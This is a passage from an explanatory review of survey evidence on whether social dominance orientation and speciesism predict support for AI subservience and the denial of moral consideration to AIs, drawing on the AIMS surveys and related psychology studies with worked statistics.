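# Social dominance, speciesism and public attitudes to AI control and AI rights: the survey evidence

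## What do social dominance, speciesism and a control stance toward AI mean, and how are they measured?

Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a person's preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. Psychologists have measured it with questionnaires since the early 1990s, and people who score high on it also tend to score high on racism, sexism and nationalism. Speciesism, a related attitude with its own questionnaires, means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Since 2021, researchers have also surveyed Americans about whether artificial intelligence should obey humans, whether some kinds of it should be banned, and what an AI that could feel would deserve.

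Some critics of AI control argue that the wish to keep AI under strict human authority comes from the same desire to dominate that shows in prejudice against people and disregard for animals. If they are right, people who favour control should tend to score high on SDO and speciesism. Another explanation is that people favour control out of caution. AI is a powerful technology that its makers do not fully understand, and someone may want it strictly controlled for the same reason they want a nuclear reactor strictly controlled, without any view about who ranks above whom. In that case, support for control should rise with how dangerous people think AI is and have little relation to SDO.

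### Social dominance orientation

In *Social Dominance Orientation* (1994), Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues introduced the concept of social dominance orientation (SDO), the degree to which a person wants their own group to "dominate and be superior to out-groups". They tested more than 70 statements and kept 14, half approving of inequality and half approving of equality. Students rated each statement from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Across 13 samples totalling 1,952 students at Californian universities, SDO had an average correlation of .55 with anti-Black racism, .47 with sexism and −.46 with concern for other people. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together.

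They also found that, in a sample of about a hundred Stanford students, those higher in SDO were more supportive of wars of dominance (r = .31) and less supportive of humanitarian wars (r = −.41). So support for force among people high in SDO depends on its purpose. If the same holds for AI, a question about controlling AI "to keep humans on top" and one about controlling it "to prevent accidents" could correlate with SDO in opposite directions, even in the same group of people.

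Ho, Sidanius and colleagues (2015) introduced the current version of the scale in *The Nature of Social Dominance Orientation*, which splits SDO into two parts. Dominance is support for some groups actively holding others down, by force if necessary. Anti-egalitarianism is opposition to making groups more equal, which people can express by peaceful means such as voting against welfare programmes. Their item sheet, *SDO7 Scale* (2015), has eight statements for each part, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor). One dominance item is "Some groups of people must be kept in their place", and one anti-egalitarianism item is "We should not push for group equality." Within each part, four statements favour hierarchy and four oppose it, so agreeing with every statement does not raise the total score.

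The critics' claim is mostly about the dominance part. The idea that some groups should be "kept in their place" is similar to the idea that "AI should be subservient", but it is hard to see why a dislike of affirmative action should carry over to machines. A study that reports only the total SDO score doesn't separate the two parts.

Ho and colleagues also changed what a high score means, from wanting one's own group on top, as in the 1994 definition, to preferring hierarchy in general, whichever group is on top. Among African Americans, those who identified more strongly with their own group scored lower on the newer scale. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. Every respondent in these surveys is human, so any ranking of humans above machines puts their own group on top, and both group loyalty and a preference for hierarchy would lead them to give the same answer.

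People tend to group SDO with two related traits when they call someone "domineering". One is right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to favour obedience to authority, convention and punishment of rule-breakers. Someone high in this trait might want AI to obey because they want everyone to obey, themselves included. Pratto and colleagues gave both scales to about 95 students and found a correlation of .14, too small to distinguish from zero. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.06 to .33, so the two traits may overlap somewhat more than .14 suggests.

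The other neighbouring concept is bossiness, which personality researchers call interpersonal dominance. It means liking to be in charge, giving directions and getting one's way. Across five samples, its average correlation with SDO was .03 on one standard personality scale and −.006 on another, so bossy people were no more likely than others to want a ranked society. A study showing that bossy people like to control their gadgets would therefore not support the critics' claim.

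### Speciesism, substratism and the moral circle

In the review *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, Pauketat (2021) treats speciesism as both ranking humans above other animals and ranking some animals above others, as when people cherish dogs and eat pigs. Psychologists measure it by how much people agree with statements about humans and animals, typically ones like the claim that, morally, animals always count for less than humans. People who score high on SDO also tend to score high on speciesism, which makes it initially plausible that the two have a common root.

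Substratism is the counterpart of speciesism for machines. Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Substratism*, define it as giving AIs less moral worth because they are made of silicon and wires rather than flesh and blood, and they developed an eight-item scale to measure it. Earlier surveys used a shorter measure, which includes the statement "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." This is the speciesism item with "animals" replaced by "artificial beings".

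Replacing animals with artificial beings in the statement changes what agreement can mean. Hardly anyone doubts that a pig can suffer, so a person who says pigs always count for less is ranking a being they know has feelings. Many people doubt that any machine can suffer, and the statement about artificial beings doesn't specify whether they can. A respondent may agree because they believe artificial beings can't suffer, and would change their answer if convinced otherwise. That is a factual belief, possibly a mistaken one, rather than a prejudice like racism. High scores on the short measure will reflect a mix of this belief and prejudice.

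A person's moral circle is the set of beings they think deserve moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, describe it as a boundary around those beings, and moral circle expansion is the widening of that boundary. The most direct survey item is "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle", with parallel items for animals and the environment.

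A yes-or-no boundary is crude because most people care more about their sister than about a stranger, and more about a stranger than about a hen. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, allows for degrees. Respondents see a list of entities, such as a family member, a co-worker, a chimpanzee, a chicken, a redwood tree and a coral reef, and answer the question "In which circle of moral concern would you put the following entities?" The more entities a person places near the centre, the more expansive their morality is considered to be. A person can have a wide circle and still be speciesist by the usual definition, for example if they place the chicken one ring further out than the co-worker purely because it is a chicken.

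### Subservience, regulation and use at will

Surveys have asked about at least three attitudes that could be called "control", and results for one do not transfer to another. The wordings below come from the 2021 AIMS questionnaire, which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) published in full in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

AI subservience is agreement with the statement "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans." A 2010 essay by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson on robots as slaves inspired the item. "Subservient" can mean obedient or lower in status, and the item does not separate the two. It also leaves out the word "sentient", so someone who pictures a robot vacuum cleaner can agree without thinking about status.

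Support for regulation or bans concerns what people may build. One item reads "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." The survey's index of caution averages this item with two others, which propose bans on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids, so two thirds of the index concerns altered humans more than AI systems. Regulation also includes measures weaker than bans. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, separates strong measures, such as banning data centres, from soft ones, such as slowing AI development.

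"Use at will" means agreeing with the statement "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to." This attitude is the closest to what the critics have in mind.

A person can accept that AI should be subservient and regulated while rejecting the view that people may use it at will, because the right to give orders doesn't make every order permissible. Most people think this way about working dogs. They think a police dog should obey its handler and the state may regulate who breeds and trains such dogs, but the handler may not beat the dog for fun.

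Regulating AI and using it at will even conflict, because a ban on building sentient AI limits what humans may do. Someone who believes that humans may do as they please with machines has a reason to oppose the ban, while someone who thinks a feeling machine would have moral claims has a reason to support it, since the surest way not to mistreat such a machine is not to make one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a moratorium to avoid creating artificial suffering, and his argument helped inspire the survey's caution items. Other AIMS items propose bans that are plainly for the AIs' benefit, such as a ban on putting sentient AIs to work without their consent. Support for a ban is therefore almost no evidence, by itself, of whether a respondent is hostile to AIs or worried on their behalf.

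The use-at-will statement is also one of the two items in the survey's substratism index. Anyone who counted it as a control attitude and then correlated control with substratism would be partly correlating the item with itself.

### Correlations, coefficients and reliability

In a hypothetical survey, SDO correlates .30 with support for AI subservience. Perceived threat (the belief that AI may harm oneself, one's country or future generations) correlates .50 with that support and .40 with SDO.

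An r of .30 is respectable for attitude research but still modest. Its square, .09, is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. If scores on both are bell-shaped, about 60 of every 100 people in the upper half on SDO would also be in the upper half on subservience, compared with 50 by chance. So even with a correlation of this size, many people who favour subservience would score low on SDO.

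The standardized coefficient, β, answers a narrower question: how far does the outcome shift, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed? With two predictors the arithmetic is short. For SDO,

β = (.30 − .50 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .10 / .84 ≈ .12

and for threat the same calculation gives about .45. Most of SDO's apparent link with subservience was running through threat: people high in SDO saw AI as more dangerous, and people who saw AI as dangerous wanted it subservient.

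The β of .12 may support the caution reading less than it appears to. Ho and colleagues connect the dominance part of SDO with a strong focus on competition and threat between groups. If a preference for dominance leads some people to see AI as a threat, holding perceived threat fixed removes part of the effect under study, and the β understates the case for domination. If threat perception has other causes, the r overstates that case. A single survey cannot determine whether SDO causes threat perception.

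Reliability is the consistency of a measure. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and how closely they correlate. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, alpha is roughly k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄). The 14-item SDO scale of Pratto and colleagues had an average alpha of .83, which corresponds to an r̄ of only about .26. A scale with enough items can therefore be reliable even if the items correlate weakly with each other. With the same r̄, a two-item scale would have an alpha of about .41. The SDO scale was also consistent over time, with a correlation of .81 between the scores of 25 students who took it twice, three months apart.

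Unreliable measures bias correlations toward zero, and researchers can estimate by how much. The correlation of .14 between SDO and right-wing authoritarianism came from scales with alphas of .80 and .78. Dividing .14 by the square root of .80 × .78 gives .18, the corrected figure that Pratto and colleagues report. Researchers can't make this correction for AI subservience from one round of answers, because it is measured with a single item and so has no alpha. A weak correlation with it might reflect a weak link or just a noisy question.

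### The AIMS survey

Most of the evidence on AI subservience and AI rights comes from one project, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, began the survey in 2021.

| Wave | Dates | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November to December 2021 | 1,232 |
| 2023 | April to May 2023 | 1,169 |
| 2023 supplement on AI safety, regulation and language models | May to July 2023 | 1,099 |
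| 2024, main sample | November to December 2024 | 1,099 |
| 2024, comparison sample from the recruitment platform Prolific | November to December 2024 | 1,510 |

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) used the 2021 method for the second main wave, with one small change of wording, so the 2021 and second waves are directly comparable. The institute ran another wave in 2025, again with a supplement.

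The polling company Ipsos recruited the main samples to match the US population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers then weighted the answers to census figures. Weighting reduces precision, so the 2021 sample of 1,232 people is about as informative as a simple random sample of 942, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points for any result. In samples of this size, correlations as small as .07 are statistically significant, so the size of a correlation in AIMS data matters more than its significance.

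Samples with matching demographics can still differ in their opinions. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared the two 2024 samples and found significant differences on 82% of the items. The Prolific respondents were more liberal, more familiar with AI and less threatened by it, but they also showed less moral concern for AIs. Among them, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the main sample. Adjusting for demographics did not remove the differences. Much academic work on attitudes to AI relies on Prolific, so its percentages, and perhaps its correlations, need some caution.

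The survey gave respondents definitions of some key terms. "Robots/AIs" meant any intelligent entity built by humans, now or in the future, with or without a body, from robots to problem-solving programs to virtual copies of human brains. "Sentience" meant "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The survey did not define "moral circle" or "welfare", and Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 report that some people may have misunderstood these terms. The breadth of "robots/AIs" is probably the bigger problem, because two people who disagree about subservience may be thinking of different machines.

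For most attitude items, people chose one of six degrees of agreement or "No opinion". The published percentages leave out people with no opinion, who made up 14% on the subservience item. For index scores and correlations, the researchers placed them at the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The regression tables in the 2021 report give unstandardized coefficients, measured in points on the answer scale, so they are not comparable with β values from other studies.

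The sponsor, the Sentience Institute, has a stake in the subject because it works for moral circle expansion, which Pauketat describes as a key strategy for reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale, particularly among artificial beings. That outlook shows in the choice of questions and in the vocabulary. The 2021 report, for example, describes substratism as prejudice. The researchers acknowledge that a long questionnaire about sentient AIs, with items on torture and respect, may also nudge people toward sympathetic answers. However, they registered their hypotheses and predictions before seeing the data, and they published the data and code. The questionnaire also includes items on threat and subservience that give unsympathetic respondents plenty to agree with.

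The 2021 AIMS questionnaire contains no SDO scale, and the 2023 wave reused it, which is a more serious limitation for the critics' claim. Researchers can use AIMS to relate subservience to threat, substratism and views about animals, but evidence on SDO has to come from other studies. For example, Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans and measured SDO alongside substratism, perceived threat and moral consideration of AIs.

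## Do people who favour human hierarchies also rank humans above animals?

People who favour human hierarchies also tend to rank humans above animals. Psychologists have found moderate correlations, from .27 to .56, between social dominance orientation (SDO) and speciesism. The expectation about AI grew out of this work. If people who accept ranking among humans also rank humans above pigs and chickens, they may rank humans above machines too. How well the finding supports that inference depends on why the two attitudes are correlated.

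### A test on Canadian students

Dhont, Hodson and colleagues (2014), in *Social Dominance Orientation Connects Prejudicial Human-Human and Human-Animal Relations*, surveyed psychology undergraduates at a Canadian university and analysed the answers of 191, nearly four in five of them women. The students rated six SDO statements and eight statements about animals, on topics such as fur, rodeos, zoos and cheap meat. To measure ethnic prejudice, the researchers asked them to mark on a "thermometer" how favourably they felt toward immigrants, Black people, ethnic minorities, Aboriginal people and Muslims.

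Speciesism correlated .34 with ethnic prejudice, so students who were colder toward minorities also tended to be more willing to see animals used. SDO correlated .56 with speciesism and .45 with prejudice. Dhont and colleagues suspected that SDO explained the correlation between speciesism and prejudice. If so, the two should be only weakly correlated, if at all, among students with the same SDO score.

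A partial correlation estimates what remains of a link between two measures once a third is held fixed. With s for speciesism, p for prejudice and d for SDO, the formula is

partial r = (r_sp − r_sd × r_pd) / √((1 − r_sd²)(1 − r_pd²))

The product r_sd × r_pd is the correlation that speciesism and prejudice would have if SDO were the only thing connecting them. Here it is .56 × .45, or about .25, which is most of the observed .34. The bottom of the fraction rescales the remainder, because people with the same SDO score differ less from one another on the other two measures. With the students' numbers,

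partial r = (.34 − .252) / √(.686 × .798) = .088 / .740 ≈ .12

Dhont and colleagues report the same partial correlation of .12, which was not significantly different from zero (p = .17). Their result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.05 to .29, so SDO might explain the whole link between speciesism and prejudice in these students, or only a small part of it.

When they instead held prejudice fixed, SDO and speciesism still correlated at .49, and when they held speciesism fixed, SDO and prejudice still correlated at .33. They took this as evidence that SDO underlies both speciesism and prejudice. But the contrast is partly arithmetic. A correlation vanishes in this test when it equals the product of the other two, and that product is smaller than either of them. So only the weakest of the three correlations can vanish, and in this sample that was the one between speciesism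 and prejudice.

The students' average SDO score was 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.02. Even a student one standard deviation above average, at about 3.1, disagreed on balance with the case for hierarchy. Few people in the sample favoured human hierarchies in any ordinary sense, so the correlation mostly compares firm egalitarians with milder ones. Dhont and colleagues reply that such low scores are typical of broader adult samples too. That is fair, but it means the literature contains little evidence about people who openly want some groups above others.

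### The Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model

In 2016, Dhont, Hodson and Leite developed this idea into the Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*. According to the model, prejudice against human outgroups and support for exploiting animals go together because a desire for group dominance contributes to both. The researchers tested the model in three new samples, then pooled the results with those from the Canadian samples.

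| Sample | People | SDO and speciesism | Prejudice and speciesism | Prejudice and speciesism, SDO held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, students | 191 | .56 | .34 | .12 |
| Belgium, students | 118 | .40 | .32 | .13 |
| UK, students and some of their parents | 198 | .37 | .19 | .00 |
| US, white adults recruited online | 573 | .40 | .21 | .04 |
| Pooled | 1,080 | .43 | .24 | .06 |

The pooled remainder after controlling for SDO is .06, with a 95% interval from −.004 to .116, which is much narrower than the interval for the Canadian result alone. Questionnaires measure SDO imperfectly, and an imperfect control variable normally removes too little of a link, so a remainder this small is more impressive. The Canadian correlation between SDO and speciesism now looks high, since the correlation was .40 or just below in all three later samples.

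The three new studies also measured right-wing authoritarianism. Eating meat and wearing leather are customs in all these countries, so people might defend them out of respect for tradition rather than an interest in dominance. In the Belgian sample, authoritarianism correlated .29 with speciesism. With both traits in the model, SDO had a β of .34, while authoritarianism had a β of .11, which was not significant. The British figures were almost the same, .33 and .10. Authoritarianism mattered more for prejudice against people, at least in Belgium, where its β (.43) was larger than SDO's (.33).

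In the American sample, people who called themselves conservative were more speciesist than others with the same SDO and authoritarianism scores. Dhont and colleagues suggest that animal rights has become a left-wing cause, so some people take a side on it according to their political label. SDO was also independently linked to speciesism in that analysis.

The British and American studies included a scale of "vegetarianism threat", with items such as the claim that the rise of vegetarianism endangers the country's cultural customs. People high in SDO felt this threat more (β = .33 in the UK and .47 in the US, controlling for authoritarianism and, in the US, political orientation), and people who felt it were more speciesist. Perceived threat accounted for part of the link between SDO and speciesism, but a direct link remained in both countries. Dominance and threat are therefore hard to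 separate even in attitudes to animals, which have no hostile intentions towards people as a group.

### The Speciesism Scale

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) pointed out in *The Moral Standing of Animals* that many of the statements about animals in these studies mix a moral view with a factual one. The scale in the British and American samples, for instance, counted it as speciesist to agree that curing cancer will require further animal research. Someone could believe that and still want animal testing stopped.

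Caviola and colleagues wrote 27 statements meant to avoid such problems, after taking comments from experts including the philosophers Peter Singer and Oscar Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise. All three are well-known critics of speciesism, so the scale reflects a critic's idea of the attitude. The researchers gave the statements to 1,108 Americans online and used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers tend to vary together. The statements fell into two clusters, one about speciesism in general and one about whether eating meat, fish, milk and eggs is wrong. The researchers dropped the second cluster. The two correlated only −.35, so many people reject speciesism in the abstract but still eat meat.

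The researchers picked ten items from the first cluster, found that several were near-duplicates, and kept six. These cover animals' moral worth in general, the right to use them at will, circuses, trade in animals, medical experiments and legal rights for chimpanzees. The six-item version fitted the answers of a new sample of 187 people well. The AIMS substratism index adapts the items on moral worth and use at will.

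To check stability, the researchers invited 677 people to retake the scale after four weeks, and 333 did. Their two scores correlated .88. This is close to the highest correlation possible for a scale with an alpha of about .90, so almost nobody's underlying position relative to the others had changed. Four weeks is a short time, but the result rules out that people make up their answers on the spot.

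Caviola and colleagues then gave the scale to 242 Americans along with measures of prejudice, ideology and empathy. The right-hand column holds SDO fixed.

| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | SDO held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SDO | .42 | |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| System justification (seeing society as fair) | .25 | .15 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
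| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |

The SDO figure is nearly identical to the pooled .43 from the earlier studies, although most of the items are different. In the model's central test, controlling for SDO reduced the correlation between speciesism and racism from .32 to .01, but about half the correlation between speciesism and sexism remained. Caviola and colleagues' conclusion that SDO accounts for the relation between speciesism and other prejudices is therefore too strong.

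Two of the smaller correlations are also uncertain. Because the researchers ran nine tests, they set a stricter threshold for significance, and the correlation with authoritarianism did not meet it. They count the correlation with homophobia as significant, yet it is the same size as a correlation with open-minded thinking (−.17) that they describe as falling short of the threshold.

Gender may explain some of the link between sexism and speciesism. Men scored 3.82 on the Speciesism Scale and women 2.91, a large gap by the standards of attitude research. Two attitudes can correlate because men and women differ on both, even if SDO plays no part. Graça (2018), in *Why are women less likely to support animal exploitation than men?*, examined whether SDO and empathy explain the gender gap.

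### Larger and more varied samples

These studies sampled students and online volunteers, who don't represent the general public, and most were done in English-speaking countries. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) used two existing surveys with much broader samples. Neither survey includes an SDO scale, so they can show whether prejudice against people goes with a low regard for animals, but not whether SDO explains the link.

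The larger dataset came from the 2008 European Values Survey and covered 56,759 people in 46 countries. Respondents picked from a list the groups they would not like as neighbours, and rated the statement that humans were meant to rule over nature. People who rejected neighbours of another race had 28% higher odds of giving a more supremacist answer. That difference is modest. If half of those who accepted such neighbours agreed with the statement, about 56% of those who rejected them would agree. After Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religiosity and political orientation, the figure fell from 28% to 22%, in a smaller group of 44,833 people with complete answers. The remaining association was about as strong as the one between being religious and endorsing human rule.

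People who rejected a wider set of marginalised groups, such as immigrants, Jews, gay people and drug addicts, were also more likely to give supremacist answers. Rejecting groups that are not usually marginalised was not significantly associated with such answers. This fits the idea that ranking matters more than a general dislike of people. However, the outcome is a single item about nature more broadly, not just animals. Its phrase "meant to" also assumes that the world has some purpose, which could by itself lead religious respondents to agree.

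In the other dataset, 1,566 Dutch adults answered questions about immigrants in February 2012 and about meat in October. Because the surveys were eight months apart, a passing mood can't have produced the correlations. People more hostile to immigration thought better of meat from conventional pig and chicken farms (r = .22), were less willing to eat meat substitutes (−.22), felt less discomfort about meat production (−.17) and ate meat more often (.12). Eight of eleven such associations remained after controlling for demographics.

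The belief that this kind of meat production is morally acceptable was not among the eight. Its correlation with prejudice was only .09 and was no longer significant after the controls. This belief is arguably the closest of the eleven measures to a moral judgement about animals. Several of the stronger associations are with eating habits, which also depend on cooking, money and what people's parents ate. Jaeger describes the associations as "not large" and says that prejudice against people may not be among the better predictors of how someone regards animals.

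### Ranking humans above nature

To measure the wish for human rule directly, Uenal, Sidanius and van der Linden (2022) introduced ecological dominance orientation (EDO), a preference for an order in which humans stand above other animals and the natural environment. The EDO scale is based on a popular picture that contrasts humans at the top of nature with humans as one part of it. In two preregistered studies with 715 people in the United States and Germany, EDO and SDO each predicted lower support for policies against climate change with the other held fixed.

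In five further preregistered studies, with 2,407 people in two countries, EDO also predicted sexism, speciesism and dehumanisation beyond what established measures of ideology did. So a view about humanity's place in nature is partly a separate attitude, not just SDO applied to a new target. Many religious and humanist traditions hold both that humans rightly rule the planet and that all humans are equals. The link between EDO and speciesism is less informative than the others, since both scales measure how far a person puts humans above animals.

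The two parts of SDO may also relate differently to speciesism. Stanley et al. (2017) separated them in a study of environmental attitudes and found that people high in anti-egalitarianism were less willing to make sacrifices for the environment and less inclined to accept climate change. The links with dominance were weaker or absent. Dhont and colleagues and Caviola and colleagues used older SDO scales that give only a total score, so the correlations they found with speciesism may not come from dominance, the part relevant to the critics' claim.

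### Does SDO cause both attitudes?

Dhont and colleagues describe SDO as the root of speciesism and prejudice. Their test can't establish that, because other causal orders would produce the same results. Suppose a boy's family teaches him that some creatures exist to serve others (speciesism). He comes to think of people in the same way (SDO), and ends up looking down on immigrants (prejudice). In a population of such boys, holding SDO fixed would remove the link between speciesism and prejudice, as it does in the published data.

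Some of the same researchers have proposed a similar explanation. The psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson argue in their Interspecies Model of Prejudice, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, that belief in a deep divide between humans and animals comes first, because likening a group of people to animals only degrades them if animals already rank low. Experiments that change how people see animals bear on this model, but the correlations are compatible with both accounts.

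The one study from a neighbouring subject that followed people over time does not favour SDO as the cause. Stanley et al. tracked environmental attitudes for five months and found that neither part of SDO predicted how those attitudes changed. Instead, climate change denial predicted later change in anti-egalitarianism, and pro-environmental attitudes predicted later change in the dominance part. This is the opposite of what one would expect if SDO were simply the cause. However, five months may be too short for a stable trait to show its effects, and findings about climate attitudes may not apply to attitudes to animals.

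Low empathy is another possible common source of SDO and speciesism. In the sample of 242 Americans, empathic concern was linked to speciesism slightly more strongly than SDO was, and its correlation with speciesism was still −.31 when SDO was held fixed. The paper doesn't report the reverse calculation, but its figures imply a correlation of about −.52 between SDO and empathic concern. The partial-correlation formula then gives about .24 for SDO and speciesism with empathic concern held fixed, down from .42. So a lack of sympathy may account for a good part of what looks like a preference for hierarchy. Caviola and colleagues call empathy an additional and independent route to rejecting speciesism.

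Even if SDO does come first, it may not involve any wish to dominate animals, a possibility Dhont and colleagues raise against their own model. People high in SDO might resist a higher status for animals because it would make comparing human groups to animals a less effective way of keeping those groups down. Dhont and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the psychologists Milfont and Sibley, in which SDO predicted support for a new mine when only high-status groups would benefit, but not when everyone would. This suggests that high scorers cared about the ranking of people rather than about nature. They propose a matching experiment for animals, in which raising animals' status would affect human groups in one condition but not in the other.

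### Shared wording

The Canadian study's two questionnaires cover different topics, so similar questions are unlikely to explain much of the correlation between them. The SDO items are about groups in society, such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups", while the animal items are about specific practices like rodeos and fur. Half the items on each scale are also worded in the opposite direction, which offsets any tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

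Similar wording and a general tendency to agree with statements could inflate the Speciesism Scale's correlation with SDO a little more than that of the older items. Its statement that animals always count for less than humans has the same form as the SDO claim that some groups are simply inferior to others, and only one of its six items is reversed. If these effects were large, the scale should have correlated more strongly with SDO than the older items did, and it didn't. Jarmakowski-Kostrzanowski and Radkiewicz (2021), in *Social dominance orientation predicts lower moral condemnation of causing harm to animals*, asked people to judge harm done to animals rather than to agree or disagree with general principles, and those high in SDO condemned the harm less.

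Another objection, raised by some psychologists, is that people filling in the SDO scale think of a particular group, such as a racial minority, so the scale measures their racism. Dhont and colleagues answer that there would then be no reason to expect SDO to predict attitudes to animals. In the Canadian data, SDO and speciesism still correlated at .49 among students with equal ethnic prejudice, which supports their answer.

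### How much SDO leaves unexplained

A correlation of .43 means that SDO and speciesism share about 18% of their variation. Out of 100 people in the upper half on SDO, about 64 would also be in the upper half on speciesism. Dhont and colleagues say that a model with SDO alone is "not sufficient". Caviola and colleagues also found that people value some species less than others even when their beliefs about intelligence and sentience are taken into account, so differences in factual belief can't explain all of the remaining variation in speciesism.

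The newest results show a weaker link between SDO and speciesism. *They're not like us* (2025), a study presented at a psychology conference in Belgrade, found a correlation of .27 among 655 participants aged 18 to 80. With a sample that size, the true value probably lies between about .20 and .34, entirely below the interval for the earlier pooled estimate (.36 to .50). SDO, authoritarianism and political ideology together explained only 8% of the variation in speciesism. The correlation is in the same direction as before but little more than half as strong, which could be due to a wider age range, a different country or the choice of items.

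The same study measured the belief that life is a competitive jungle in which people must fight over scarce resources, and the belief that the world is a dangerous place. Adding these beliefs as predictors raised the explained variation in speciesism by five percentage points. People who saw life as a jungle were more speciesist (β = .22), while people who saw the world as dangerous were less speciesist when the other predictors were held fixed (β = −.15).

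Two other recent studies support the original model more directly. *People with dark personality traits show less concern for animal rights* (Dolan, 2025) describes this research by the psychologist Marija Branković and colleagues, whose participants were mostly young adults and students. In the first study, of 369 people, those higher in psychopathy and sadism were more speciesist. In the second, of 234 people, SDO fully accounted for the link between psychopathy and speciesism, and authoritarianism added little. People with more empathy were less speciesist, both directly and through lower SDO, but the empathy questions were specifically about animals, which explains some of that link. Branković finds the role of SDO hopeful, since people learn ideologies of superiority and can unlearn them.

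Animals also differ from human outgroups in ways that limit how far the pattern generalises to AI. Dhont and colleagues note that animals can't organise to improve their position, and that people do not see them as political or economic rivals. The perceived threat comes from vegetarians and vegans instead. Many people do worry that AI will take their jobs, so a respondent may have reasons to rank machines below humans that studies of speciesism could not have detected.

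## Does social dominance orientation predict who denies AIs moral consideration?

In the most detailed survey to measure both, social dominance orientation (SDO) barely predicted who denied AIs moral consideration. Drawing on the research on animals, Pauketat and Anthis had preregistered the prediction that people higher in SDO would give AIs less moral consideration. In their three main analyses, SDO's coefficients ran from −.10 to .02, and none was significant. SDO correlated only weakly with substratism, the counterpart of speciesism for machines.

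### A sample from 2021

Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 Americans through Prolific and analysed responses from the 283 who passed an attention check. Their average age was 34, 60% were women and 68% were white. They averaged 2.96 on a political scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). About 39% owned a robot or AI device, and 4% worked with one.

The questionnaire asked about AIs "that exist in 2021", and Pauketat and Anthis announced the published paper in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents were mostly judging machines they had never dealt with, and many were probably picturing film robots, voice assistants and vacuum cleaners. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans attributed more mind to AIs in 2023 than in 2021, and felt more moral concern for them. A higher average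 doesn't by itself change how SDO relates to these attitudes.

### Nine measures of moral consideration

Respondents answered the SDO items in the first part of the survey, which also included a few questions about robots, such as how much consciousness the average robot has. The order within that part was random, so some people saw the robot questions before the SDO items. The questions measuring nine outcomes came later in the survey. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in each outcome all the predictors together explained.

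| Outcome | What it measures | Scale | Average | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current mind perception | How far AIs of 2021 can think and feel | 0–100 | 36.4 | 28% |
| Future mind perception | The same for future AIs | 0–100 | 54.8 | 44% |
| Current sentience value | Whether current AIs' feelings are worth as much as human feelings | 1–7 | 1.9 | 48% |
| Future sentience value | The same for future AIs | 1–7 | 3.2 | 59% |
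| Moral expansiveness | How close to the centre of moral concern people place 12 entities | 0–36 | 17.3 | 17% |
| Moral exclusion of AIs | Denying that considerations such as fairness apply to AIs | 1–7 | 5.0 | 70% |
| AI rights activism | Willingness to campaign for AIs | 1–7 | 2.7 | 66% |
| AI policy support | Support for policies such as a ban on cruel treatment of AIs | 1–5 | 2.5 | 63% |
| Donation | Money given to charity out of a $2 bonus | $0–2 | $0.29 | 19% |

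Two of the nine measures have little to do with AI. Ten of the 12 entities in the moral expansiveness measure are people, animals, plants or a coral reef, and the other two are a robot and an AI. The donations went mostly to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, and the best predictor of giving was following a diet that restricts animal products.

Pauketat and Anthis used factor analysis to find answers that vary together, and sorted the outcomes into three kinds: mind perception, psychological expansion (how wide a person's moral circle is) and practical consideration (fairness, rights and policy). They reported one outcome of each kind in full (future mind perception, moral expansiveness and moral exclusion) and put the other six in a supplement. Moral exclusion is a good stand-in for the practical outcomes, since it correlated −.80 with rights activism and −.81 with policy support.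 Their discussion lists SDO among the predictors that mattered less than they had expected.

The survey tests the idea that people who like ranking human groups will also deny machines moral concern. This is related to attitudes to AI control, but none of the nine outcomes measures those attitudes directly.

### The stepwise regression

The survey measured more than a dozen traits and attitudes, many of which overlap. To separate them, Pauketat and Anthis added predictors to a regression in six steps:

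1. Demographics, including age, gender, income, religion, diet, political orientation and how often the person dealt with AI
2. Outlook: how much a person plans for the future, and how abstractly they think
3. SDO and science-fiction fan identity
4. Broad beliefs and traits, such as global citizenship, openness to experience and techno-animism
5. Attitudes to technology, including substratism and perceived threat
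6. Emotions felt toward AIs

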